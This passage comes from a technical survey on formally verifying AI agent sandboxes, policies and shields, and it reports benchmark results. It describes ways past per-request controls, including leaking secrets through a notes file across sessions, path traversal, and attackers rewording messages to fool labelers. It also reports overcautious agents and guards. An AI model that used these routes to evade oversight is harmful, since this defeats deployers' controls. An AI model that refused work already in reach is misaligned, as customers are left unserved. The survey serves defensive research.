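| GET on any issue of one software project | GET on everything NVIDIA has on the site | Exceeds it |
| Searches limited to NVIDIA's projects | The same search without the limit | Exceeds it |
| Requests from one program, `gh` | Requests from any program in the same folder | Exceeds it |
| Everything except POST under `/admin/` | POST to `/admin/settings` | Exceeds it |

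A proposal can stay within the boundary and still grant far more access than the agent needs. For example, after the supervisor refuses a GET request for issue 123, the agent might ask for access to every path. The boundary may allow this, so zredlined suggests a second test, for *narrowness*, that compares the proposal with the refused request. In one version, a proposal is approved automatically only if each change covers one program and one destination, keeps the same method as the refused request, and uses no wildcard that covers whole folder trees. A proposal that exceeds these limits isn't necessarily harmful, but a person should review it.

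The plan described this work as an experiment and explicitly not as a gate for production use. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page now presents the prover as one of the product's four main parts. The prover either establishes that permissions stay within a boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it. OpenShell is still young. It joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in November 2026, in a tier that CNCF (2026) reserves for experimental projects with little testing in production.

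### What has to be true outside the formulas

A containment proof compares two formulas, so each formula must mean the same as the policy the software enforces. For Cedar, Amazon used the proof language Lean to verify the analysis components that translate policies into formulas and convert the solver's answers back into concrete Cedar requests. In June 2026, an early draft of OpenShell's containment check handled programs, hosts, ports, methods and paths, but returned "unsupported" for policies with deny rules, limits on search terms or ranges of network addresses. Returning "unsupported" is right, because a prover that ignored a deny rule in the boundary would treat the boundary as wider than it is and could approve a proposal that exceeds it.

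The server that receives the request also has to interpret it the same way the policy does. The path `/v1/users/../admin` starts with `/v1/users/`, so the formula accepts it, but many servers interpret `..` as "go up one level" and would return `/v1/admin`. The supervisor can prevent this by simplifying every path before it applies the policy. Similarly, a boundary that allows only GET requests protects data from changes only if the server never changes anything in response to a GET.

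Finally, the agent must have no way out of the sandbox except through the supervisor. According to NVIDIA, the sandbox's controls stay in place when an agent runs code it has written or starts other programs. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the sandbox and inserts them only into requests that have passed its checks. An agent that bypassed the supervisor would still lack the credentials for most services.

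### Two permitted requests and one leak

Even if all of this holds, the containment query covers only one request at a time. Suppose the policy and the boundary both let an agent read a file of customer records, to answer questions about them, and post to a public website, to publish product news. An agent that reads the records and then posts them has leaked them through two permitted requests, but the solver still correctly reports that the policy stays within the boundary.

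A policy that judges each request by itself cannot stop an agent from reading secret records and then posting, unless it prohibits one of the two requests altogether. As InfoQ explains, Cedar returns the same decision for the same request whatever happened before. If it allows a post when the agent has read nothing secret, it also allows the same post after the agent has read the records. A prover can at least warn that a policy allows both requests. The first version of OpenShell's prover, which zredlined (2026) submitted in April, looked for ways that a policy lets data leave the sandbox.

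A policy that remembers one bit, "has read a secret", can permit both activities and still prevent the leak. It is a state machine with two states:

| State | Read the records | Post to the website |
|---|---|---|
| Has not read a secret | Allowed; moves to the other state | Allowed |
| Has read a secret | Allowed | Refused |

In TLA+, `seen` is the remembered bit and `leaked` records whether the agent has posted after reading a secret. Both start as false.

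```
Read ==  /\ seen' = TRUE               \* effect: the policy remembers
         /\ UNCHANGED leaked

Post ==  /\ ~seen                      \* guard: no secret read so far
         /\ leaked' = (leaked \/ seen) \* a post after a read is a leak
         /\ UNCHANGED seen

NoLeak == ~leaked
```

Without the guard on `Post`, TLC prints the trace Read, Post. With the guard, only the two states in the table are reachable, and neither has a leak. The specification counts every post after a read as a leak, including harmless ones, because nobody can predict what the model will write. `Post` must also stand for every request that can carry data to an outsider, including GET requests, since the agent can put the secret in the URL.

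### What the model checker adds

A solver could also have checked the guard by treating `seen` as another field of the request and confirming that the policy never allows a post when `seen` is true. But the solver takes the value of `seen` as given. Only a search through sequences of steps can show whether `seen` is true whenever it should be.

Suppose the agent keeps a file of notes, and the policy resets `seen` at the start of each session. This seems harmless, because a new session begins with an empty conversation and the model no longer has access to the old one. A specification of this arrangement needs two more variables, one for whether the model has the secret in its current conversation and one for whether the notes contain it. TLC then finds a leak after five steps:

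| Step | `seen` | Secret in the conversation | Secret in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | No |
| Read the records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start a new session | No | No | Yes |
| Read the notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Post to the website | No | Yes | Yes |

The policy allows all of these steps, including the last, because `seen` is false at that point. The solver's result about the guard is still correct, but `seen` no longer describes what the agent has access to.

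One fix is for the harness to mark the notes file as secret if the agent writes to it while `seen` is true, and to set `seen` whenever the agent reads a marked file. Then `seen` is true exactly when the secret is in the conversation, and TLC finds four reachable states and no leak. The sensitivity labels in Sistla and colleagues' system extend this to every file. Someone still has to decide which data is secret to begin with, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* notes that such methods often need extensive human annotation.

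### Policies with a memory

In the summer of 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. According to InfoQ, a rule can check whether something happened within a certain period, how often it happened, how many different values occurred, or what the amounts add up to. The first kind of check is enough to express "no posting after reading a secret" for a fixed period. AgentCore Policy already supports Dogwood, but Amazon says the open-source interpreter is only for exploring and testing the language.

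The error with the shared refund budget can recur in these rules. Amazon's example is a 5,000-dollar limit on transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once, and all three pass because none has finished. If the rule adds up requested transfers, it blocks the third. The two versions differ by one word, and both work when transfers happen one after another.

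Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions that refer to the past, as Dogwood's can, so a team that uses such conditions can no longer prove what its policies allow. Amazon made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Dogwood's rules also depend on a complete and authentic log of events. If the entry for reading the records is missing, the effect is the same as if the bit had never been set.

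NVIDIA may face the same choice. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons for replacing OpenShell's existing policy format with Cedar: it makes the comparison of policies decidable, is an open industry standard, and offers a path to temporal policies, which are rules about the order or timing of events. The paper only previews the temporal policies, as work still to come. The first and third reasons conflict, at least in Amazon's version, where a policy loses its formal analysis once it refers to the past.

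A policy that remembers only a few bits can be checked exhaustively. To test whether a proposed policy stays within a boundary policy, an engineer can specify both, feed them the same requests, and have a checker search for a sequence that the proposed policy allows in full but the boundary policy refuses at some step. If each policy remembers one bit, the pair has at most four states, and a solver can cover all possible requests in each state. Running totals and time windows are harder to check because the number of possible histories quickly becomes too large to search.

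## Keeping a restricted agent able to finish its task

An agent that refuses every request would pass all of these checks, so deployers also need to know how many tasks their agent completes within the rules and how the harness can raise that number.

### Two small models and a verifier

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model was tested in three arrangements. In the first, every tool call ran immediately. In the second, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier, which could reject a call and explain why. The third added the company's rules to the verifier's prompt. Each model attempted every task three times in each arrangement, for a total of 2,970 runs.

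A run was a *safe success* if it left the database in the right final state and a separate script found no violation of the rules. The table gives the share of such runs:

| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier without the rules | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
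| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The verifier stopped up to 94.1% of the non-compliant calls, but a single missed violation makes a run unsafe, and safe success stayed below 5% in eleven of the twelve cells. Most completed tasks involved a violation, usually because the agent acted on information it had not properly obtained.

Safe success was just as low without a verifier, so these numbers don't show that blocking calls keeps agents from finishing. Runs with rejections but no tool errors reached the right final state almost as often (18.7%) as runs with neither (21.3%). Runs with both did much worse, at 7.7%. The "tax" in the title is the extra computation, which took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

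Papers on other systems report gains on similar tasks. Agent-C, which enforces formal rules, raised task success by about three percentage points, and *Soteria* reports much larger improvements. One reason for the difference may be that Sah and colleagues used a prompted language model as the verifier, and it had trouble determining whether the data in a call came from an earlier result. They recommend using ordinary code, which can check this exactly. Their harness also let a call through after three rejections in a row, although this happened in only 28 runs.

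Scoring may explain the difference in results better than model size does, since Agent-C did far better with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Agent-C and *Soteria* test their runs against the same formulas they enforce, while Sah and colleagues used a separate audit.

The systems also differ in what happens after they refuse an action. An agent told only that its action was refused has to find another way to finish its task, and sometimes its earlier steps have ruled out every alternative.

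### A purchase that breaks no rule

Suppose an AI agent must book a flight and a hotel, and its only rule is that total spending may not exceed 1,000. One flight costs 700 and another costs 500. The agent learns the hotel's price, either 350 or 450, only after buying the flight, because the price depends on the arrival time.

Buying the flight at 700 obeys the rule but leaves 300, which is too little for the hotel at either price. The harness will then correctly refuse every attempt to book the hotel, so the agent never completes the trip.

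The harness can avoid this by working out in advance from which states the agent can still succeed, whatever the environment answers. It starts with the finished trips and works backwards:

*W*₀ = the states with a flight and a hotel

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ ∪ {agent's turn: *some* permitted action leads to *W*ᵢ} ∪ {environment's turn: *every* possible answer leads to *W*ᵢ}

The agent needs only one good action because it can choose that action. It cannot choose the hotel's answer, so all possible answers have to be good. The computation repeats the second line until it adds no more states:

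| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flight at 500 with a hotel at 350; the same with a hotel at 450 | The trip is complete |
| 1 | 500 left, hotel costs 350; 500 left, hotel costs 450 | The agent can book the hotel |
| 2 | 500 left, price still unknown | Both answers lead to a state from round 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 left, no flight | The agent can buy the flight at 500 |

The fourth round adds nothing. Of the nine reachable states, three remain outside, and all three have 300 left. The harness should therefore also refuse any action that leads to one of them. In TLA+, this adds a line to the guard for buying a flight:

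```
Buy(price) == /\ flight = 0               \* guard: no flight so far
              /\ price <= left            \* guard: stay within the budget
              /\ left - price >= 450      \* new guard: any hotel still fits
              /\ flight' = price
              /\ left' = left - price
              /\ UNCHANGED hotel
```

A third flight at 600 would show why the computation distinguishes "some" from "every". Buying it would leave 400, which is enough if the hotel costs 350 but not if it costs 450. The agent could still succeed after this purchase but couldn't guarantee it, so the new guard would refuse the flight.

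The result depends on what the specification assumes about the environment. If the airline allows free cancellation, the agent can return to the start after buying the wrong flight, and all nine states belong in the set. If the hotel could charge any amount, no purchase would be safe, so the agent could not start. The designer would then have to accept some risk, set a maximum price, or have the agent ask the customer.

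The extra guard keeps success within reach, but it still cannot make the model book anything.

### Supervisors and shields

In the 1980s, control engineers developed a theory of such restrictions for factories and communication networks. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a *supervisor* that observes a system's events and can disable some of them, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. Similarly, a harness can refuse a purchase but can't set the hotel's price.

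The designer marks the states in which a task is complete. A supervised system is *nonblocking* if every run can be extended to one of these states. Ramadge and Wonham report that there is always a single least restrictive solution, which permits every run that any other solution permits. It may permit nothing, as with the hotel that can charge any amount. Computing this solution takes time polynomial in the number of states, although state explosion remains a problem.

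Their example is a maze of five rooms with a cat, a mouse and one-way doors. The supervisor can close any door except one. The cat and the mouse must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. In the solution, if the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor locks the mouse in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor locks the cat in and opens only rooms from which the mouse can return. Returning to the starting rooms corresponds to completing the trip in the travel agent example.

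For the travel agent, this theory gives the same answer as the backward computation. The two would differ if the hotel could also reply "ask again later". The hotel might give that reply forever, so the backward computation finds no guarantee of success. A nonblocking supervisor would allow this, because a price might still arrive. Allowing it amounts to a fairness assumption about the hotel.

Ramadge and Wonham also show that two supervisors can each be nonblocking and still block the system when they work together. For example, one rule might require a manager's approval before a refund, while another requires the refund before the manager is asked. The agent can finish under either rule alone, but not under both. A company that combines policies from several departments therefore has to check them together.

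In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues add a *shield* that keeps the program from breaking rules during and after learning. They compute the shield in advance from the rules and a rough model of the environment, treating the problem as a game between the program and the environment. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a rule violation, whatever the program did next.

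One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but up to two litres may flow in each second while none flows out, so the tank could reach 100 litres and overflow after three seconds. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres. Within these limits, the learning program can still look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

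This shield enforces only safety properties. A shield built from the budget rule alone would let the travel agent buy the flight at 700, because the agent can then stay within the budget forever by buying nothing else. The specification must also require a completed trip to prevent the purchase.

### A shield that gives advice

*MENTOR* (October 2026) combines rules about what an agent may do with duties it must complete. It turns a company's manual into a shield for tool calls in four steps. In its running example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and economy is full.

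**Translation.** One language model translates the manual into temporal logic, with separate constraints on the arguments of calls. Another writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the labels with the formulas, and the models revise both until they agree or reach a limit. For one route, the formulas include:

1. (¬booked) **W** distance_checked
2. **G**(short_distance → **G** ¬flight_booked)
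3. **F** booking_confirmed

**W** means the left side must hold until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies the first two formulas. The third creates an obligation that lasts until a booking succeeds.

A program turns the temporal formulas into a game graph, on which the agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses a call, and the environment determines the call's result. Each point on the graph records which requirements remain.

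At each point where the agent chooses a call, the program marks a call as *unsafe* if it would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and as *progressing* if it would bring an open duty closer to completion. The call that ends the task, `done`, is unsafe while a duty is open.

**Advice.** When the agent proposes a call, the shield finds the current point on the graph and checks the arguments separately. If it refuses the call, it suggests a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments, which an SMT solver finds. A request for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago might go as follows:

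| Proposed call | Response | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | Refuse | Check the distance first |
| Check the distance | Run; the result is 700 km | A booking is still due |
| Book a business-class flight | Refuse, because the customer gave no urgent reason | Book the same flight in economy |
| Book an economy flight | Run; the airline confirms | None |
| `done` | Accept | None |

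Lookahead on the graph covers only the choice of tools, while the check on arguments covers one call at a time. To avoid the flight at 700, someone would have to add a condition such as "at least 450 is left" to the formulas.

The tests on the *MANTRA* benchmark show how much the advice matters. The table gives the share of runs in which Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters, completed the task in compliance with the manual:

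| Domain | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | *MENTOR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47 tasks) | 62% | 34% | 71% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43 tasks) | 48% | 47% | 54% | 78% |
| Retail (57 tasks) | 31% | 31% | 47% | 53% |
| Airline (44 tasks) | 46% | 37% | 51% | 75% |

With DynaGuard's language-model judge, the agent often did worse than with no guard. In one airline task with another model, DynaGuard blocked a long series of calls, mostly harmless lookups, because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation. The manual did not require confirmation for lookups, so the agent had no way to proceed. AgentSpec's formal rules were more accurate but gave no guidance on what the agent should do instead. In one task, AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of these the agent never booked a flight.

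The shield was not always better. The larger Qwen3.6 did slightly better with AgentSpec than with the shield in two domains, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 67% of airline runs with or without the shield. The shield also made agents more consistent. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts on 61% of the airline tasks with the shield, compared with 34% without it.

Weak models sometimes repeat a refused call despite the advice. If the model is open, *MENTOR* can also adjust the probabilities of possible text while the model writes a call. It sets the probability to zero for text that leads only to unsafe calls and raises it for text that leads to calls that advance the task. With Llama 3.1, this raised the share of airline tasks completed in all five attempts from 36% to 57%. Stronger models usually did better with written advice alone.

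The shield also relies on a language model to translate the customer's request and any free-text results into terms that the formulas use. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did this translation, 68% when a small open model trained for the job did it, and 2% to 7% when off-the-shelf open models did it.

The duty to finish has a limit as well. In the *MANTRA* tests, the shield stopped refusing `done` after 25 calls, even if duties were still open. Without such a limit, an agent that can't complete its task could never stop.

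### A plan that the harness checks first

*Soteria*, updated in November 2026, has the agent write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a state machine in which each step makes at most one tool call and a guard decides which branch to follow. A plan for cancelling a flight reservation might read:

```
look up the reservation
compute the hours since booking
if hours <= 24:  cancel the reservation and finish
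otherwise:       refuse and finish
```

Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, checks three things about such a plan. Let Σ(*s*) be everything the plan guarantees about its data when it reaches state *s*:

1. **Tool contracts.** Every call meets the tool's precondition *P*. If the call has the guard *g*, then Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*.
2. **Progress.** The plan never gets stuck. Every state must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must be true: Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ.
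3. **Policy.** On every path to an end of the plan, the record of calls satisfies all the rules.

The cancellation plan passes the progress check because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24. It fails the policy check because the airline also requires the agent to confirm that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. Dafny reports which rule failed, and the model revises the plan, up to eight times in the main tests.

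A plan may end in a refusal, so the progress check alone would accept a plan in which the agent buys the flight at 700 and then refuses to continue. The designer can prevent this by adding a condition on the result, such as requiring that the agent has either booked the whole trip or spent nothing. A verifier given the possible hotel prices would then reject the flight at 700 and accept the one at 500.

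For common procedures such as cancellations and refunds, *Soteria* keeps a library of verified sub-plans that the model can combine. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

During execution, the model receives the plan's remaining steps but may depart from them. A monitor checks every call against the rules and blocks any that break them. After a block, the model can choose from the plan's remaining branches. If no plan passes verification before the retries run out, the model uses the best partly verified plan, and the monitor still enforces all the rules.

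The main test covered 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor of τ-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. Conformance with *Soteria* was 100% for all four models on all three benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed without a violation, first with no guard and then with the full system:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
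|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% → 62.0% | 34.2% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved so much on the retail tasks mainly because it had been too cautious without a plan. It had made the necessary change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. In one case, it made 11 lookups, found everything it needed for an exchange, and then transferred the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when.

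If violations don't count, the unrestricted Opus completed more Toolathlon tasks than the restricted agent, 30.2% compared with 18.6%. Many of the Toolathlon rules concern good working habits, such as reading a file again after writing it. When violations count as failures, an agent that writes a correct file without reading it back fails the task. Whether the restricted agent is better depends on how much the user values those habits.

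### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

To separate the effects, the researchers added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row is the unrestricted agent from the main test:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
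| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Plan verification alone left many violations, because a model can depart from a correct plan and some plans never pass verification. For Gemini, the monitor accounted for most of the gain. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, so the monitor's refusals did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Some of the tasks completed without the monitor broke the rules, but all of those completed with it followed them.

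The researchers did not test their monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, for which they translated their rules. It reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, and some violations remained. This suggests that the plan helps agents recover from a refusal, but AgentSpec's result also depends on how well the researchers translated the rules.

*Soteria*'s lead over AgentSpec is also less certain than it appears in the main table, because each figure there comes from a single attempt per task. When the researchers ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three planning retries, *Soteria* averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both did clearly better than the unrestricted agent, which averaged 35.2%.

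Planning also costs money. An airline task using Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 on average with restrictions and $0.32 without them. For GPT-5.4-mini, restrictions raised the cost from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. In a conversation, the model writes a new plan after every customer message. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there Opus cost $0.43 per task with restrictions and $0.97 without them, partly because the restricted agent wasted fewer steps.

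Repairing a plan could take fewer calls to the language model than rewriting it. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated household robots. About 250 lines of code check each step and give a specific reason for any refusal, such as that the robot must open the fridge before taking out a potato. If a step fails, the model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal. In tests with deliberately caused failures, this recovered as reliably as rewriting the whole remaining plan, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the model.

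*Soteria* reports 100% conformance with 98 formulas, but people had to make sure those formulas were correct. The researchers compared the generated formulas with the policies clause by clause and filled the gaps they found. When they audited the test results, they still found wrongly encoded and missing rules, which they corrected. A company would need a similar audit of its agent's real runs.

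## Where formal states and open environments part

Even human-audited formulas protect a shop only while their variables match the facts. An action can have effects that the specification leaves out. A recorded value can be out of date, software can turn a customer's words into the wrong value, and some harms involve nothing the rules cover. In all four cases, the agent can do damage even though the model checker's result is correct.

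### Effects the specification leaves out

Suppose the two-customer shop also gives its agent a command line, so that it can run a program that writes a weekly report. An engineer might specify this as follows:

```
RunReport == /\ report' = "new"                 \* effect: a fresh report
             /\ UNCHANGED <<user, refundedBy>>  \* assumption: nothing else changes
```

TLC takes the last line as given. The real program can do whatever its user account permits, which may include editing the refund table, emailing the customer list or installing more software. A specification that admits this has to let every variable take any value:

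```
RunAnything == /\ report' \in Reports
               /\ user' \in Users \cup {None}
               /\ refundedBy' \in [Orders -> Users \cup {None}]
```

Now TLC finds a violation of `OnlyOwner` after a single step. To get a useful guarantee, the engineer has to make the assumption in `RunReport` true.

Developers can replace the command line with a narrow tool, `make_report()`, whose code writes one file. They then have to write and maintain a tool for each task, and the agent cannot handle a task that nobody foresaw. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* recommends accepting these limits and building single-purpose agents, such as one that reschedules meetings, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope.

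The alternative is a sandbox that denies the program access to the refund table, whatever the program tries. The agent can still use its command line, but to report on refunds it must be able to read at least a copy of the refund data and send the finished report to the manager. The sandbox needs a separate rule to allow each of these.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proves safety for a state machine that represents an agent's software, but states that the proof does not extend to the Python program that runs. The state machine omits concurrency, timing, hardware faults and side channels, such as information leaked by how long a reply takes. The paper therefore recommends a sandbox in addition to the proof for high-assurance uses.

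### Records that go out of date

An agent may read a record, spend half a minute on its next step, and then act on a value that has since changed. Putting the guard and the effect into one transaction prevents this, but somebody still has to decide what the transaction should check.

Zheng and colleagues compared three answers on sixteen infrastructure operations. In one of them, an agent promotes a data snapshot, which makes it the copy that other programs use. The snapshot must have passed validation. Its record also has a version number that rises with every change to the record. The guards respond differently if something changes after the agent has read the record:

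| Change before the agent's write | Guard that blocks after any change in the system | Guard that compares version numbers | Guard that rechecks the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Block | Block | Block |
| Somebody updates the snapshot's audit entry | Block | Block | Allow |
| A program writes an unrelated log note | Block | Allow | Allow |

The researchers ran these cases on a real database, with a second program that made its change at the worst possible moment. All three guards prevented every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. Of the 1,600 cases in which the change was harmless, the guard that reacts to any change blocked all, the one that compares version numbers blocked 80%, and the one that rechecks the conditions blocked none. Across harmless and harmful changes together, the operation ended safely and successfully in 29.0%, 38.1% and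 74.4% of cases, respectively.

Rechecking took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs. Getting all the relevant facts into one transaction is harder. For example, an agent may delete a file only if no job refers to it, but the references are in another table. Even with a lookup added to the delete command, the agent deleted the file in all 100 trials in which a job added a reference just as the deletion started. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first eliminated the error and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. This fix requires the other program to cooperate, and a payment company is unlikely to take a lock in a shop's database. When permissions were in a separate system, 9.1% of cases ended in an unsafe write because somebody revoked the permission between the check and the write.

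The harness must also supply the version number. When the guard used the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one in its prompt in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

An agent may repeat a call after the guard refuses it. Four small open models repeated the unsafe call in 48.2% of cases when the harness returned only a notice that the version had changed and an old copy of the data. They did so in 1.6% of cases when it returned the failed condition and its current value. The guard also blocks the repeated calls, but a better message prevents many useless attempts.

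### Words turned into labels

A travel policy may allow business class only if the customer has an urgent reason. The guard is a single formula, `urgent = TRUE`, but someone or something has to decide whether "my sister is getting married on Saturday" counts as urgent. If a language model wrongly sets the variable to true, the guard passes. *MENTOR*'s success rate in one domain fell from 80% to as little as 2% when a weaker model assigned such labels.

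Small error rates add up over a long run. If each label is correct with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all labels in a run of *n* calls are correct with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per call | 10 calls | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Many wrong labels are harmless because they don't change the guard's verdict. Labeling errors are also rarely independent, although assuming so is convenient. If a model mislabels the same 1% of customers every time, 99% of runs contain no error and the rest are wrong throughout. An attacker can cause more errors than the table suggests by rewording a message until the model gives it the label the attacker wants.

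Simple software makes labelling errors too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorted 54 tools into risk categories by looking for keywords in their names, and got 47 exactly right. An early version took "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign that a user had approved something, so it counted unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals.

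*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes that tools attach labels to the data they return. In its example, a user enters a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. If the calendar had labelled the appointment as private, the harness could have blocked the email. A label can also be "unsure", and the harness then asks the user. The drawback is the work of assigning the labels.

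Asking the user only when the model reported doubt didn't work in Zheng and colleagues' tests, though it would have taken less effort. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence levels, and their confidence was hardly better than chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones. This is unsurprising, since the models' prompts contained no sign of the change that had made the action unsafe.

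The same command to a robot's arm may need to be labeled safe in some surroundings and unsafe in others. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug and harmful if it goes onto someone's hand.

### Harms nobody wrote a rule for

The guard that rechecks conditions performed best in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, but it stopped none of the five hazards that its conditions didn't cover, such as granting access after the approval had expired. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five, because in those cases the event that made the action unsafe had also changed the record's version. A guard that blocks most harmless changes can therefore give some protection when a rule has been forgotten. For a rare and irreversible operation, such as deleting a customer's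 backups, that protection may justify blocking harmless changes.

Kekatos and colleagues ran into the same problem with general rules about destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out and operating devices. They tested the rules on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. In 136 of the attacks, the last call fell into none of the five categories. Some of these calls edited a spam filter or a calendar.

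Refusing by default helps when the agent proposes a tool that no rule permits, but it also blocks legitimate new tasks until somebody writes a rule for them. It doesn't help when the agent misuses a permitted tool. The calendar agent needs email to do its job, and the harmful message was an ordinary email.

Designers can look for missing rules systematically. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation safety. The designers list everyone the agent affects and what each values, such as the user's privacy or the colleagues' need for timely notice. They turn each value into a possible loss, work out which agent behavior could cause it, and write a requirement against that behavior. This would probably have produced a rule about private appointments before the first leak, but the method only finds losses that someone taking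 part thinks of.

Nobody knows how to write formal rules for some harms. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their general rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled records of agent behavior. The rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records, or 23.6%, and 44 of the 270 safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm was misinformation, bad advice or private details in a text, and the sequence of calls looked normal. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties of meaning because they typically have no analytical form.

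### Choosing a level of description

The engineer can describe the same refund in very different terms:

| Level | What the record contains | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls | A program sends 412 bytes over an encrypted connection | Nearly everything a program does to files and networks | What the bytes mean |
| Typed tool calls | `refund(order = o1, amount = 40)` | Everything the agent does through its tools | Whether the lamp was really broken |
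| Business events | The shop compensates A for a broken lamp | Events that somebody has defined and labelled correctly | Everything else |

A rule about system calls, such as "this program may not open a network connection", holds even for programs that nobody has thought of. But a rule at that level cannot require a valid complaint before a refund. That takes a rule about business events, which fails if somebody gets the event wrong. Typed tools are a reasonable compromise for most of the rules in a company's manual. *Containment Verification* notes that its proofs depend more on how well the framework's author designed the interface than on the verification method.

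The levels can also work together. A sandbox can limit system calls, guards can check tool arguments, and a person can judge the few events that need it. Translating between levels can then introduce errors, for instance when software has to recognize a series of system calls as an upload. This may be one reason Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that was sound, complete, scalable, grounded in meaning and useful to the agent's users all at once.

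### False alarms

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to find out how often general rules would interrupt harmless work. Each of the five rules required prior approval for one kind of risky action. The main recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads.

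The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, so a shield built on them would have been useless there.

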